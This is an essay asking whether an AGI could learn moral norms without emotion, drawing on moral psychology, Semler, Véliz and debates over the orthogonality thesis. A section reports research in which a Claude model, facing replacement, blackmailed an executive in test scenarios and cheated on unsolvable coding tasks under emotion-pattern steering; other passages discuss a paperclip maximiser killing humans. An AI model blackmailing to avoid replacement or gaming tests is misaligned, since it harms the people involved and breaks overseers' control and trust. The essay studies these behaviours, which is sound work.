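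More empathy doesn't always help, either. Daniel Batson and colleagues had people listen to an interview with a seriously ill child and then decide whether to move her up a waiting list, ahead of other children. Those encouraged to imagine her feelings were more likely to move her up, yet they tended to agree that leaving her where she was would have been more moral. So a feeling can move people to act, as the fourth claim requires, but against their own judgement.

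### Intelligence, moral reasoning and conduct

The evidence so far concerns the half of premise 4 that plays down emotion. The other half is the claim that intelligence makes people good at moral judgement. If that is true, people who score higher on intelligence tests should on average be better at it.

More intelligent people tend to get higher scores for moral reasoning. Kohlberg graded people's reasons on a scale that starts with rewards and punishments for oneself and rises to general principles. James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test from this work. People taking this written test choose which considerations matter most in a moral dilemma, and they score higher for choosing principled ones. Both methods favour people who are good with words and abstract ideas. In 1995 Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow argued that the Defining Issues Test measured little beyond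 verbal ability. Stephen Thoma and colleagues replied that the scores still predict things that verbal ability doesn't, such as opinions on public controversies.

Both answers connect moral reasoning with intelligence, which might support premise 4, but the connection may come partly from how the tests are scored. If a test gives marks for abstract principles, a person who would never break a promise but can only say "You just don't do that" will get a low score. Aharoni and colleagues' result is better evidence, because the prisoners they tested only had to identify which acts were wrong, not explain why, and those with higher IQs did better.

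The link between intelligence and moral conduct is less clear. People who score low on intelligence tests are on average more likely to have criminal convictions, but they are also more likely to have grown up poor and struggled at school, and may be more likely to get caught. Reviews going back to Augusto Blasi's in 1980 find that people with higher moral reasoning scores generally behave somewhat better, though results vary a lot between studies. Even if intelligence improves moral reasoning and moral reasoning improves conduct, the effect of intelligence on conduct can be weak. Suppose that intelligence correlated at 0.5 with moral reasoning scores and that these correlated at 0.3 with honesty. If intelligence made people honest only by improving their reasoning, its correlation with honesty would be 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and it would account for about 2% of the differences in honesty between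 people.

Experiments with games suggest another way in which intelligence can improve behaviour. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped people by their scores on an intelligence test and had them play repeated games within those groups. In the long run the high scorers cooperated much more. The difference was large when a player could gain now by cheating but would lose by it later, so the high scorers may have been better at seeing that cheating would leave them worse off. That is intelligence in the narrow sense, and it would stop producing good behaviour if cheating left them better off.

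Railton notes that people with strongly Machiavellian personalities may be quite intelligent by ordinary measures and do well for years by exploiting people who trust them. He adds that they depend on communities built by other kinds of people, and that no known society consists mostly of people who play trust games as they do. This helps explain why intelligence and cooperation often go together in societies, but a clever individual can still use her understanding of promises to break them for her own gain.

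Intelligence thus seems more closely related to how people reason about moral questions than to how they treat others. This fits premise 4 if the premise is about competence in judging, but it gives much less support to the expectation that a more intelligent agent will behave better.

### Prinz, Nichols and May

Philosophers who know this research well still disagree about what it shows. Jesse Prinz, the most thorough sentimentalist among them, thinks that to judge an act wrong is to have a sentiment about it, meaning a disposition to feel emotions such as anger at others and guilt at oneself. He has used dumbfounding and the disgust experiments as evidence, but both now look weaker than when he wrote. Other laboratories failed to repeat some of the disgust results, including his own from the bitter-drink experiment.

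Prinz's theory requires only that a person be disposed to feel emotion about what they judge wrong. Ruth can calmly judge that cheating customers is wrong, as long as she would be angry or ashamed if it happened in front of her. So a judgement made without feeling doesn't refute the theory. A counterexample would have to be someone who sincerely judged acts wrong but was never disposed to feel anything about them. Prinz can deny that psychopathic people are counterexamples by saying that their judgements aren't sincere, but this makes his theory hard to test.

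Shaun Nichols argues that people learn a set of rules, and that the rules against things they already find upsetting come to seem more serious and less dependent on authority. His evidence was that people said a disgusting breach of etiquette, such as a dinner guest spitting into his water before drinking it, would be wrong even if the host allowed it, but didn't say this about ordinary bad manners. Landy and Goodwin describe a later study by Royzman, Leeman and Jonathan Baron of a similar case, spitting into a napkin at dinner. People's verdicts depended more on whether they thought the spitting affected anyone badly than on how disgusting they found it.

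Nichols's view fits the overall pattern better than Prinz's. On his view, psychopathic people and patients with brain injuries get most answers right because they have learned the rules. His view also allows intelligence to explain how people learn rules, which is the focus of his later work on Bayesian learning. If he is right, premise 4 is true of knowing the rules, but emotion explains some of the special authority that moral rules have for us.

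Joshua May, a co-author of the proposal for testing moral competence in language models, defends rationalism in his 2018 book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*. He argues that moral judgement comes from reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious, and that emotions affect it mainly by drawing attention to facts or by slowing or speeding our thinking. He cites the small effects of disgust as evidence, and he attributes the problems of psychopathic people and brain-injured patients partly to poor reasoning. Later research on disgust has supported his view. His case is weaker for emotions that a situation itself arouses, because nobody has shown that Ruth would have noticed the customer's disappointment, or given it the same weight, if she had been unable to feel anything about it.

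Part of the disagreement is about words. May counts a fast, unconscious weighing of harms as reasoning. Railton would count much the same process as affect, because it evaluates a situation and gets a person ready to respond. An experiment can't show which of them is right until they agree on what would be different if one were wrong.

Another reason the question of development is harder is that everyone in these studies had some emotions when they were young, including the psychopathic prisoners and the two adults with early brain injuries. Researchers can show that an adult makes ordinary moral judgements with little feeling at the time, as Koenigs's patients mostly did, but they can't find out whether she would have learned to make them if she had never minded being hit, wanted anyone's approval or felt sorry for a friend. Premise 4 is true only if she could have learned without those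 feelings, and no study of human beings has come close to testing that.

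## Whether something other than felt emotion can do emotion's work

Even if people can't learn to judge morally without feelings, a machine might learn some other way. People need sleep to retain much of what they learn, for example, but a computer doesn't. A defender of the argument about AGI could therefore give up premise 4 and make the weaker claim that a state nobody feels could contribute to a machine's moral competence whatever emotion contributes to people's.

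In the repair shop, emotion does at least four things for Ruth:

- It marks what matters. She forgets most of a customer's long email but remembers the line about his daughter's first race, because it worried her.
- It gives her a fast appraisal. She feels uneasy about promising Friday before she has worked out that the new wheel can't arrive in time.
- It supplies a learning signal. She feels guilty about a shift she forgot, and next time she writes it down.
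- It helps her understand other people. She imagines being the customer, and some of his disappointment rubs off on her.

### Doing the same jobs without the feeling

A program can use a number to mark what matters without feeling anything. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) surveys programs with internal states modelled on emotions. Some of them score each event for emotional importance, keep high-scoring events for longer and retrieve them first. A booking system built this way could bring up the daughter's race when someone proposed delaying the bike. The scores have to reflect what matters, however. A system that scored angry messages highly would remember the angriest customers and forget a quiet one who needed his bike more, but people's feelings can mislead them in the same way.

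Fast appraisal doesn't seem to need feeling either. Li and colleagues describe robots with battery sensors that move less, and more cautiously, as their power runs down. The robots became cautious because a flat battery would stop them finishing their task, not because anyone had programmed in a state called anxiety. Their caution protects only their own task, whereas Ruth's unease is partly about the customer. But a programmer could connect a similar warning signal to the gap between a promised date and the date the wheel will arrive.

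Railton describes affect by what it does, so an unfelt state with the same effects on attention, memory and readiness to act would serve the same function. He suggests that designers may want to copy the way affect combines information with evaluation, a combination people inherited from other animals. The programs described so far copy only parts of it. An importance score affects what a program remembers and a low battery affects how a robot moves, while a single worry can change what Ruth notices, what she remembers and whom she rings first.

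Machines already learn from signals they don't feel. Suppose a booking system estimates that promising Friday is worth 2 points. The customer then complains, and the outcome scores −6, 8 points worse than expected. If the system moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards that score, the estimate falls to 0, and the system becomes less likely to promise Friday again.

Such training may also involve something more general than a score for each action. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small language model to navigate a maze, rewarding it for reaching one kind of tile and penalising it for reaching another. In the trained model, they found a pattern of activity associated both with reaching the penalised tile and with failure on unrelated problems, such as mathematics questions. When they strengthened this pattern, the model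 backtracked and refused more often, and reported less confidence in its answers. Strengthening it also had these effects in models that had not been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used an internal measure of success and failure that already existed.

Guilt and these signals respond to different things. Ruth can feel guilty about a broken promise even if nobody finds out, but a score based on complaints won't fall if a harmed customer doesn't complain. An unfelt signal could replace guilt only if it responded to the broken promise itself. Getting a machine to detect the right thing would be hard, and making the signal felt would not solve that problem.

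Understanding other people is the hardest case, because people seem to use their own feelings to do it. Railton gives his students a version of the trolley problem in which you can save five people by beckoning to a man across the track, who would step in front of the trolley and stop it. Between 60% and 70% say you shouldn't, although you never touch him. In another version, you wave five workers off the track, and a bystander sees you, steps onto the track and dies. Between 70% and 90% say you should wave. Railton also asks the students how they would feel about meeting the dead man's family. They expect to feel guilt and regret after waving, with some hope that the family might understand, but regret and shame after beckoning, with little understanding from the family.

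These are classroom polls, and Railton calls them only suggestive. He takes them to show that people judge an act partly by simulating it, asking what sort of person would do it and whether they could face others afterwards. A machine could run much of the same simulation without feeling ashamed. It would have to predict that the family would find beckoning much harder to forgive than waving, and let that prediction affect its decision.

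### How much other people's goals count

Simulation without feeling is enough only if, as Railton stipulates, the machine gives other people's goals intrinsic weight. Suppose two booking systems both predict that making a promise the shop can't keep would benefit the shop by 5 points and harm the customer by 8. The first gives the customer's loss a weight of 0, so it scores the promise at 5 − (0 × 8) = 5 and makes it. With a weight of 1, the second system's score is 5 − (1 × 8) = −3, so it tells the customer the truth.

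The two systems understand the customer equally well. A better simulation might correct the 8 to a 9, but it wouldn't change the weight from 0 to 1. Railton's point about simulation therefore shows that a machine could know what the customer will feel. The proviso has to supply everything that separates a considerate machine from a swindler. The weight must also be intrinsic, because a system that counted the customer's loss only to avoid a bad review would stop counting it when no review was likely.

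A sentimentalist could say that feeling gives other people's goals this weight, and that Ruth minds about the customer's disappointment because she feels some of it herself. That may be true of Ruth, but a number in the reward was enough to make the agents trained on Overcooked recordings give money away, at least in a very simple game. A more capable machine would need a weight that lasted when nobody had set it by hand, which leaves the problem of where such concern could come from.

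Even a lasting weight wouldn't be enough for moral judgement because, as Sparks objects, people can want terrible things. The machine would also have to judge which goals deserve weight.

### Semler's unconscious robot

A machine might have unfelt substitutes that do all these jobs and still not be a moral agent. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines engineers asking philosophers to help them build a robot that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. The engineers can give it any ability except consciousness, so it has no subjective experience and feels no emotions. Semler thinks the project could succeed. She considers four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that none of them requires consciousness.

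One is intentional action, for which the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. She can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it. Semler favours a theory on which a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action.

The robot also needs moral concepts. It could know who is bound by a promise, what cancels it and what someone owes after breaking it, even if it had never felt let down. Semler compares this to knowing that sandpaper is rough without having touched any. Pain is a harder example, but she points out that people apply their concept of pain to others without feeling anything. The robot could know that people want pain to stop, that pain changes what they do and that causing it is bad.

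Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares someone without them to a blind woman who has a device that identifies colours but can't understand why people connect certain colours with certain moods. Semler replies that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people and investigate why. Semler also thinks it implausible that the woman has no concept of red.

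A moral agent must also respond to moral reasons. In the repair shop, that means noticing that a customer is relying on the shop on Friday, counting that against closing early, and deciding differently if he had cancelled. Semler accepts that feelings help people do this, but an agent that learned of the customer's plans from a written description would have the same information. Feelings also mislead people, especially when their own interests are involved. The capacity to respond to moral reasons is close to moral competence, so if she is right about it, competence does not require felt emotion.

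The last capacity Semler discusses is moral understanding. She uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving the explanation in your own words, and applying it to similar cases. Firsthand experience can deepen your understanding, but people who have never been refugees can grasp why it matters that someone is one. Many people also understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, even though nobody knows what it is like to be one.

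The octopus example is weaker than it looks, because everyone who understands this has been hurt. Semler accepts that her examples involve conscious people and that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. She therefore claims to have partly shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary, who should explain what it adds once an agent has all the other abilities.

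### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, tries to say what it adds. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and break promises as people do, but it would feel no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. Véliz thinks that AI systems are something like this. Her central argument runs roughly as follows:

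1. To act for a moral reason, you must value something.
2. A being that can't feel can't value anything.
3. So a being that can't feel can't act for moral reasons, and isn't a moral agent.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The shopper's aching arms are a reason for a person to help, but Véliz says they are only part of an instruction for the robot, which has no desires and no idea how aching arms feel. At most, its "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with a number for the importance of each. The booking system's weight of 1 is such a number, so Véliz would say the system doesn't value the customer's interests at all. She thinks a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it doesn't have to have felt every kind of pain.

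Part of Véliz's case is out of date. In 2021 she wrote that we can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. The shop's owner can now tell a language model why a reply is unfair to a customer and get a better one. But Libert and colleagues found that models also change their decisions when only the wording changes, so a better reply doesn't show that the model responded to the reason. Véliz could also accept that reasons affect what a model does and still deny that anything matters to it.

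Semler answers that an agent without consciousness could still desire that other people do well, and act on that desire. She adds that such an agent might have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying selfish ones. That doesn't follow, because an agent with no reason to be selfish may have no reason to be kind either. Her main reply is better, which is that if a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, Véliz is wrong to say that the robot carrying the shopping can't have one.

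Semler and Véliz disagree about premise 2 of Véliz's argument, and the zombie example doesn't settle the dispute. Semler says that a zombie would use moral concepts exactly as people do, and sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible for harming someone. Véliz can agree about how it would behave and still say that it values nothing. If "valuing" something means having feelings about it, premise 2 is true by definition, but Semler can then deny that moral agents need to value things in that sense. If it means reliably protecting something, even when that requires sacrifice, an unfelt state might be enough.

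Véliz's view is most plausible for a being that has never felt anything. It could learn which acts people call bad, much as you could learn the rules of a game without seeing why anyone would want to win. Semler could point to people born unable to feel physical pain, who can understand why it is wrong to break someone's arm. But these people have still been lonely, frightened or disappointed. No human being can provide a clean test of Véliz's view, a problem that also affects the research on emotion in moral judgement.

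The conclusion that an AGI could learn moral norms doesn't depend on who is right, since a moral zombie would apply the norms as well as anyone. The dispute matters more for responsibility. Véliz argues that if AI systems aren't moral agents, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do. When the shop's system promises an impossible date, the customer should then be able to hold the owner or the developer to account.

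### When an unfeeling agent shouldn't decide

Semler (2025) doesn't think that an unfeeling moral agent would be suitable for every moral decision. In her extended abstract *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, she rejects what she calls Indifference, the principle that there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to an unconscious one as the decision-maker. The principle is tempting because we should be indifferent between two human doctors who are equally good at medicine and moral judgement.

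She gives two differences between human agents and the machines that don't apply to the doctors. Human agents can be harmed or wronged, and she assumes that unconscious ones can't. Human agents also feel emotions, while the machines have at most states that work like emotions. She thinks these differences matter in decisions that involve relationships or some forms of responsibility. For example, a customer whose wedding bike the shop has ruined may want an apology from someone who is sorry. An unfeeling system couldn't give him that, even if it chose fair compensation and worded the apology perfectly.

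This is compatible with her other argument, because she doesn't claim that people would make better decisions. It also limits what the argument about AGI can show, since an AGI could be as competent as the best person in the shop and there might still be things that a person ought to do.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) describes patterns inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and affect what the model does. These findings make it harder to assume, as the discussion so far has, that today's AI systems either have emotions or lack them.

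The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had Claude write short stories about characters who felt each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To get each emotion's pattern, they averaged the activations across its stories and subtracted the average for the other emotions' stories. If an activation averaged 0.9 in stories about desperation and 0.2 in the rest, its value in the "desperate" pattern would be 0.7.

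The patterns responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said he had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to dangerous levels, changing only the number in the message, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weakened. Williams also reports that the main way the 171 patterns differed from each other correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

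To test whether the patterns affected behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model was working, a technique called steering. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated patterns for pleasant emotions. Strengthening such a pattern while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity.

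They then used a test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Across a set of similar scenarios, the model used blackmail 22% of the time without steering. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), reports that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and that doing the reverse lowered it to 0%.

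The other patterns didn't divide into good and bad influences. Williams notes that strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. According to Anthropic, a moderate increase in "anger" made it more common, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had no secret left to use as a threat. Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail. These results come from an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says the released model rarely blackmails anyone in such tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the patterns can influence a serious decision, but it provides little evidence of how often the released model would behave badly.

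The researchers found a similar effect in programming tasks that Claude could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked as Claude considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. It faded once the trick worked. Across a set of such tasks, strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating, and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it.

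When the researchers weakened "calm", the model's text filled with capital letters and celebrations. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. So a calm tone is weak evidence that an emotion-like state isn't affecting a model's decisions.

### Neither feeling nor its absence

The study doesn't show that Claude felt desperate. The researchers found the patterns using stories about characters, and the same patterns are active when the model represents a user's emotions or a character's. Williams points out that believing a friend is upset is different from being upset yourself, and that an actor can track a character's pain without being hurt. He thinks the patterns could be preferences, judgements about value or part of playing a role. Pleasant states should also make an agent seek more of whatever causes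 them, and unpleasant states less, but he finds little evidence that these patterns have that effect.

Goldenberg and Gross don't think the patterns in Claude work enough like emotions to count as emotions, even if we ignore feeling. In their view, an emotion includes an interpretation of a situation and then reorganises how a person deals with it. Fear narrows your attention, speeds up your decisions and prepares you to act, and it lasts long enough to shape what you do next. They find some evidence of interpretation in Claude but think the patterns only alter its output, as any other information about the context would. They don't require a body or consciousness, since they accept that a frightened crowd can have a collective emotion.

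They are right that the study mostly measured what the model produced, but that leaves open what happened to its processing. They say that each step of the model's computation has a fixed structure, with no narrowing of attention. But a fixed structure can still give some information more weight, and the rise and fall of the "desperate" pattern during a programming task looks a little like an emotional episode. However, Anthropic describes the patterns as mostly local, following whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, even if it belongs to a character in a story. Researchers could test for narrowing by steering the model towards fear and checking whether it then neglects facts unrelated to the threat.

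The study also doesn't show that Claude feels nothing. Finding a mechanism that produces emotional behaviour doesn't rule out feeling, because people have such mechanisms too. A scientist could record the brain activity behind Ruth's guilt and predict that she will apologise, and she would still feel guilty. Whether a state with some of an emotion's effects is also felt depends on what consciousness requires, which the experiment didn't investigate. Anthropic likewise says that its results don't show whether language models feel anything.

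### Why "intelligence, not emotion" is too simple

Language models probably have these patterns because they learned to predict human writing. An angry customer writes a different email from a satisfied one, and someone who feels guilty makes different choices from someone who feels vindicated, so a system that represents these emotions will predict text better. Later training teaches the model to play a helpful assistant. Anthropic suggests that when the developers' instructions don't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it has learned about human behaviour, including emotional reactions.

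This is a problem for premise 4 as applied to such systems. Their skill at predicting text is intelligence in the narrow sense, and they acquired emotion-like states while developing it. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to blackmail someone, although nothing in the emails had changed, so the pattern influenced the decision much as a mood might influence a person's. A defender of the premise might reply that the model only knows a lot about emotions, and that knowledge belongs to intelligence. But if the pattern were only knowledge, we would expect it to help the model predict what desperate people do, but not to change the model's own decisions.

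An emotion-like state can reduce moral competence as well as support it. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* describes a case in which such a pattern led Claude to work efficiently through its remaining tasks. In the blackmail test, the same "desperate" pattern made the model act worse for no morally relevant reason.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that current language models have a limited but genuine form of functional emotion, and distinguishes this from emotional character. Aristotle thought that a person of good character reliably gets angry at the right things and to the right degree, which requires much more than having a state that works like anger.

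Some people have hoped that machines would judge better because they have no emotions to distract them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, argued in 2010 that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration wouldn't affect them. That lack of emotional influence may hold for a simple targeting program, but we can't assume it for a system built on a language model. Developers also can't solve the problem just by training a model to sound calm, which Anthropic warns might teach it to hide its emotion-like states without removing them. For example, after failing several times to find a free slot, a booking system could write a calm email promising an appointment on a Friday that is already full.

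An AGI that had never learned from human writing might have no such states, and "intelligence, not emotion" could then describe it accurately. But it would have missed most of what people have written about promises, and would have to learn about promises some other way.

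## Knowing a norm and acting on it

An AGI that had learned all about promises might still not keep them. A person can judge that she ought to cover a colleague's Saturday shift but stay in bed anyway. Most people mind letting somebody down at least a little, which limits the gap between their judgments and their actions. Whether a machine would mind depends on what it wants, and some philosophers think we could infer almost nothing about that from its intelligence.

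### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to something else. If a shop's booking system kept promises only because broken ones cost the shop money, keeping promises would be an instrumental goal.

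Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could learn every human norm and use them to predict what people will do. It might keep its promises for years if that helped it get more materials. But if it could one day make more paperclips by killing everyone, nothing it had learned about murder would give it a reason not to. Bostrom thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

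The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. An AI that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that would take the agent 20 years to consult. Neither exception rules out a goal because it is cruel or pointless.

Armstrong defends this narrower version by considering what would follow if it were false. If no highly intelligent agent could have paperclips as its final goal, then a society with vast resources and every incentive would fail to build such an agent even after trying for a million years. Neither training nor evolution could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. He adds that a well-resourced human society would also have to be incapable of pursuing the goal itself, which seems absurd. This last point is weaker, because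 people who made paperclips only to avoid being shot would have survival as their final goal. But his other points are persuasive. He also points to the variety among clever people, with examples of scientists and mathematicians ranging from Darwin, whom he calls very humanitarian, to Ted Kaczynski, who posted bombs to strangers.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly criticizes people for sliding from this modest claim to a much stronger one and so overestimating the chance of hostile AI. Armstrong expects developers to aim at a narrow range of goals, and he treats the thesis mainly as a warning that they can't count on an intelligent AI having good goals.

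### Questioning the goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the paperclip story relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is the narrower one, the ability to find means to a given goal. An agent with general intelligence can also step back and ask what the problem is. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may notice that the point of the game isn't to beat her, and let her win.

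Müller and Cannon argue that a machine would need general intelligence to threaten humanity. A program that thinks only about chess moves can't take over the world, because it knows nothing beyond the game. To become dangerous, it must consider that somebody might switch it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. But if it can think that broadly, it should also be able to question whether winning matters so much. They imagine a superhuman Go program that can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They see no principled reason why it could reach the first conclusion but not the second.

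They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, and they accept that a very capable machine with only that kind of intelligence could do serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could certainly consider the thought about promises. He doubts that it would then change its goal, because it would judge any new goal by its current one, which is to make paperclips. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping that goal and only a million by switching to protecting ecosystems, then by that standard it should keep its goal.

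Häggström allows that a machine might sometimes change its final goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy a paperclip-making machine and every paperclip it finds, unless the machine adopts ecosystems as its goal instead, in which case the AI will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Switching goals then produces more paperclips, so the machine switches. Bostrom describes a less exotic case, in which an agent may miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it. If others can inspect its goals, it could gain by making it a final goal to honour its commitments. A shop's booking system that did this to attract customers would then keep its word even when that lost the shop money. But customers would have to be able to see that the change was real, which is difficult if the system's goals are spread over billions of numbers.

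The reply works for a machine with one clear goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never been just paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admits that this answer is a little circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. He shows how a pure paperclip maximiser would reason, but not that a machine with general intelligence would be one.

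### A shared root

Railton offers a different reason for hope. He suggests that ethics and general intelligence may have a common source, so that removing a machine's responsiveness to ethical concerns would seriously damage its ability to solve problems. If developers instead added ethics to an already complete general intelligence, somebody could presumably remove it and leave the intelligence intact.

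Part of his evidence is the trouble psychopathic people have with attention and planning. He also argues that the most effective learners work together. Self-driving cars that shared their data would learn safe driving much faster than cars that used it to gain an advantage over each other.

The cars are not a very good example, however, because their manufacturer could program them to pool what they learn without making any of them considerate. Machines might be able to learn from one another over a network without the trust and fairness that people may have needed.

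Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, in reply to both Railton and Müller and Cannon, that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as wanting to do what is right. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in following them. If it wants only paperclips, discovering that it morally ought to stop making them gives it no motive to stop.

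This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon, whose argument is mostly about which thoughts a machine could have. It fits Railton less well. By sensitivity to ethical concerns he means a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them, and a machine that noticed a customer's distress and ignored it would have only half of this capacity. If the whole capacity develops along with general intelligence, some of the motive comes with it. Dung points out that even then Railton would have shown only that intelligent systems tend to be moral, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. But a strong tendency would still be very good news for the owner of the repair shop, who cares about how an actual machine is likely to behave rather than which machines are possible.

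Whether there is such a tendency is an empirical question. The blackmail test described earlier is some evidence against a close connection, because Claude's problem-solving seems to have been working well when it failed to respond ethically.

### How people change their goals

Ruth might have taken her job for the wages and found a year later that she cared whether a customer got to his race. People also give up careers, leave religions and stop eating meat after thinking it over. If people can reason their way to new final goals, it is not obvious why a machine couldn't.

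One of Dung's two answers is that people's final goals may be their basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. If so, people are more like the paperclip maximiser than they seem. But a hunger striker refuses food for the sake of a cause. Dung could say that she still wants to eat and that another desire outweighs this one. That other desire would then govern what she does, and either it is a basic drive too or she acquired it in a way his answer doesn't explain.

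His other answer is that machines may differ from humans. If developers set a machine's goals by a process unrelated to its reasoning, its goals and intelligence could be independent even if ours are not. This answer is more convincing, but it depends on how developers train the machine.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people's goals drift. We often don't know exactly what we want, and some of our goals conflict. We may also have goals about our goals. For example, someone who isn't fond of children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it is born. She may already have wanted to become someone who loves a child. Häggström's view is less flattering. He suggests that people try one purpose after another because they lack the machine's clear insight into its own goals. His example of a human as single-minded as the machine is a heroin addict who robs his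 elderly mother.

On either account, people can revise their goals because they have many, which they only half understand, and can use some to criticise others. A machine with a similar mixture could do the same. Language models learn from the writing of people with all sorts of aims, so in this respect they may be more like Ruth than like the paperclip maximiser. But this kind of reflection has to start from an existing concern. Ruth came to care about the customers partly because she already disliked disappointing people, and the paperclip maximiser has no such dislike.

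### Moral truths that motivate

The machine would not need to start with any kindness if moral truths could move whoever understood them. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considers moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard theory of what advanced AI would want, and he develops the point in his reply to Müller and Cannon. The argument goes like this:

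1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally.

Premise 1 is moral realism. Without it, the machine could learn which acts break the Ten Commandments, or which increase suffering, and still pursue paperclips instead. Premise 2 is needed because moral truths might exist but be impossible for anyone to discover. Premise 3 is a strong form of motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. Häggström calls the premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they are all true.

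Even if a machine that knew the moral truth would act on it, people might not like the result. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that the moral truth is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are probably not the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure, so a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something that produces more pleasure from the same amount of matter.

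Dung uses the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers to show how popular the premises are. Among specialists in metaethics, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 25.88% towards anti-realism, and 11.40% gave some other answer. On moral motivation, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism, 44.80% towards externalism, and 16.74% gave some other answer. Externalism is the view that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. The survey did not ask about premise 2, but Dung says few philosophers now defend moral scepticism.

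If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists (0.65 × 0.41) would accept both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. The argument also needs a stronger form of internalism than usual. Many internalists say only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Others say that a stronger motivation can override the moral one. Ruth, in bed on Saturday, may have some motivation to go to the shop, and a machine could likewise have a slight motivation not to murder and a much stronger one to make paperclips.

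Dung sets these weaker versions aside and argues that even the strong one wouldn't help. He uses the amoralist, a familiar figure in this debate. One example is a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and always knows the right thing to do, but doesn't care about doing it. Externalists say that she judges some acts wrong and is unmoved. Strong internalists can accept that such a professor could exist, but they say that she isn't making real moral judgements. When she says "wrong" she may only mean "what other people call wrong", or she may not fully grasp what the word means.

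Strong internalism also allows for a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. It implies only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

A defender of Häggström's argument might answer that people can make real moral judgements, so a machine that can't isn't an AGI. Dung would say that the machine falls short because its judgements don't motivate it, and that it could have any level of intelligence in every other way. The defender can insist on the definition, but the company could still have a machine that does everything except make real moral judgements, and the shop's owner would still have to find out whether the moral judgements of the machine on sale motivate it.

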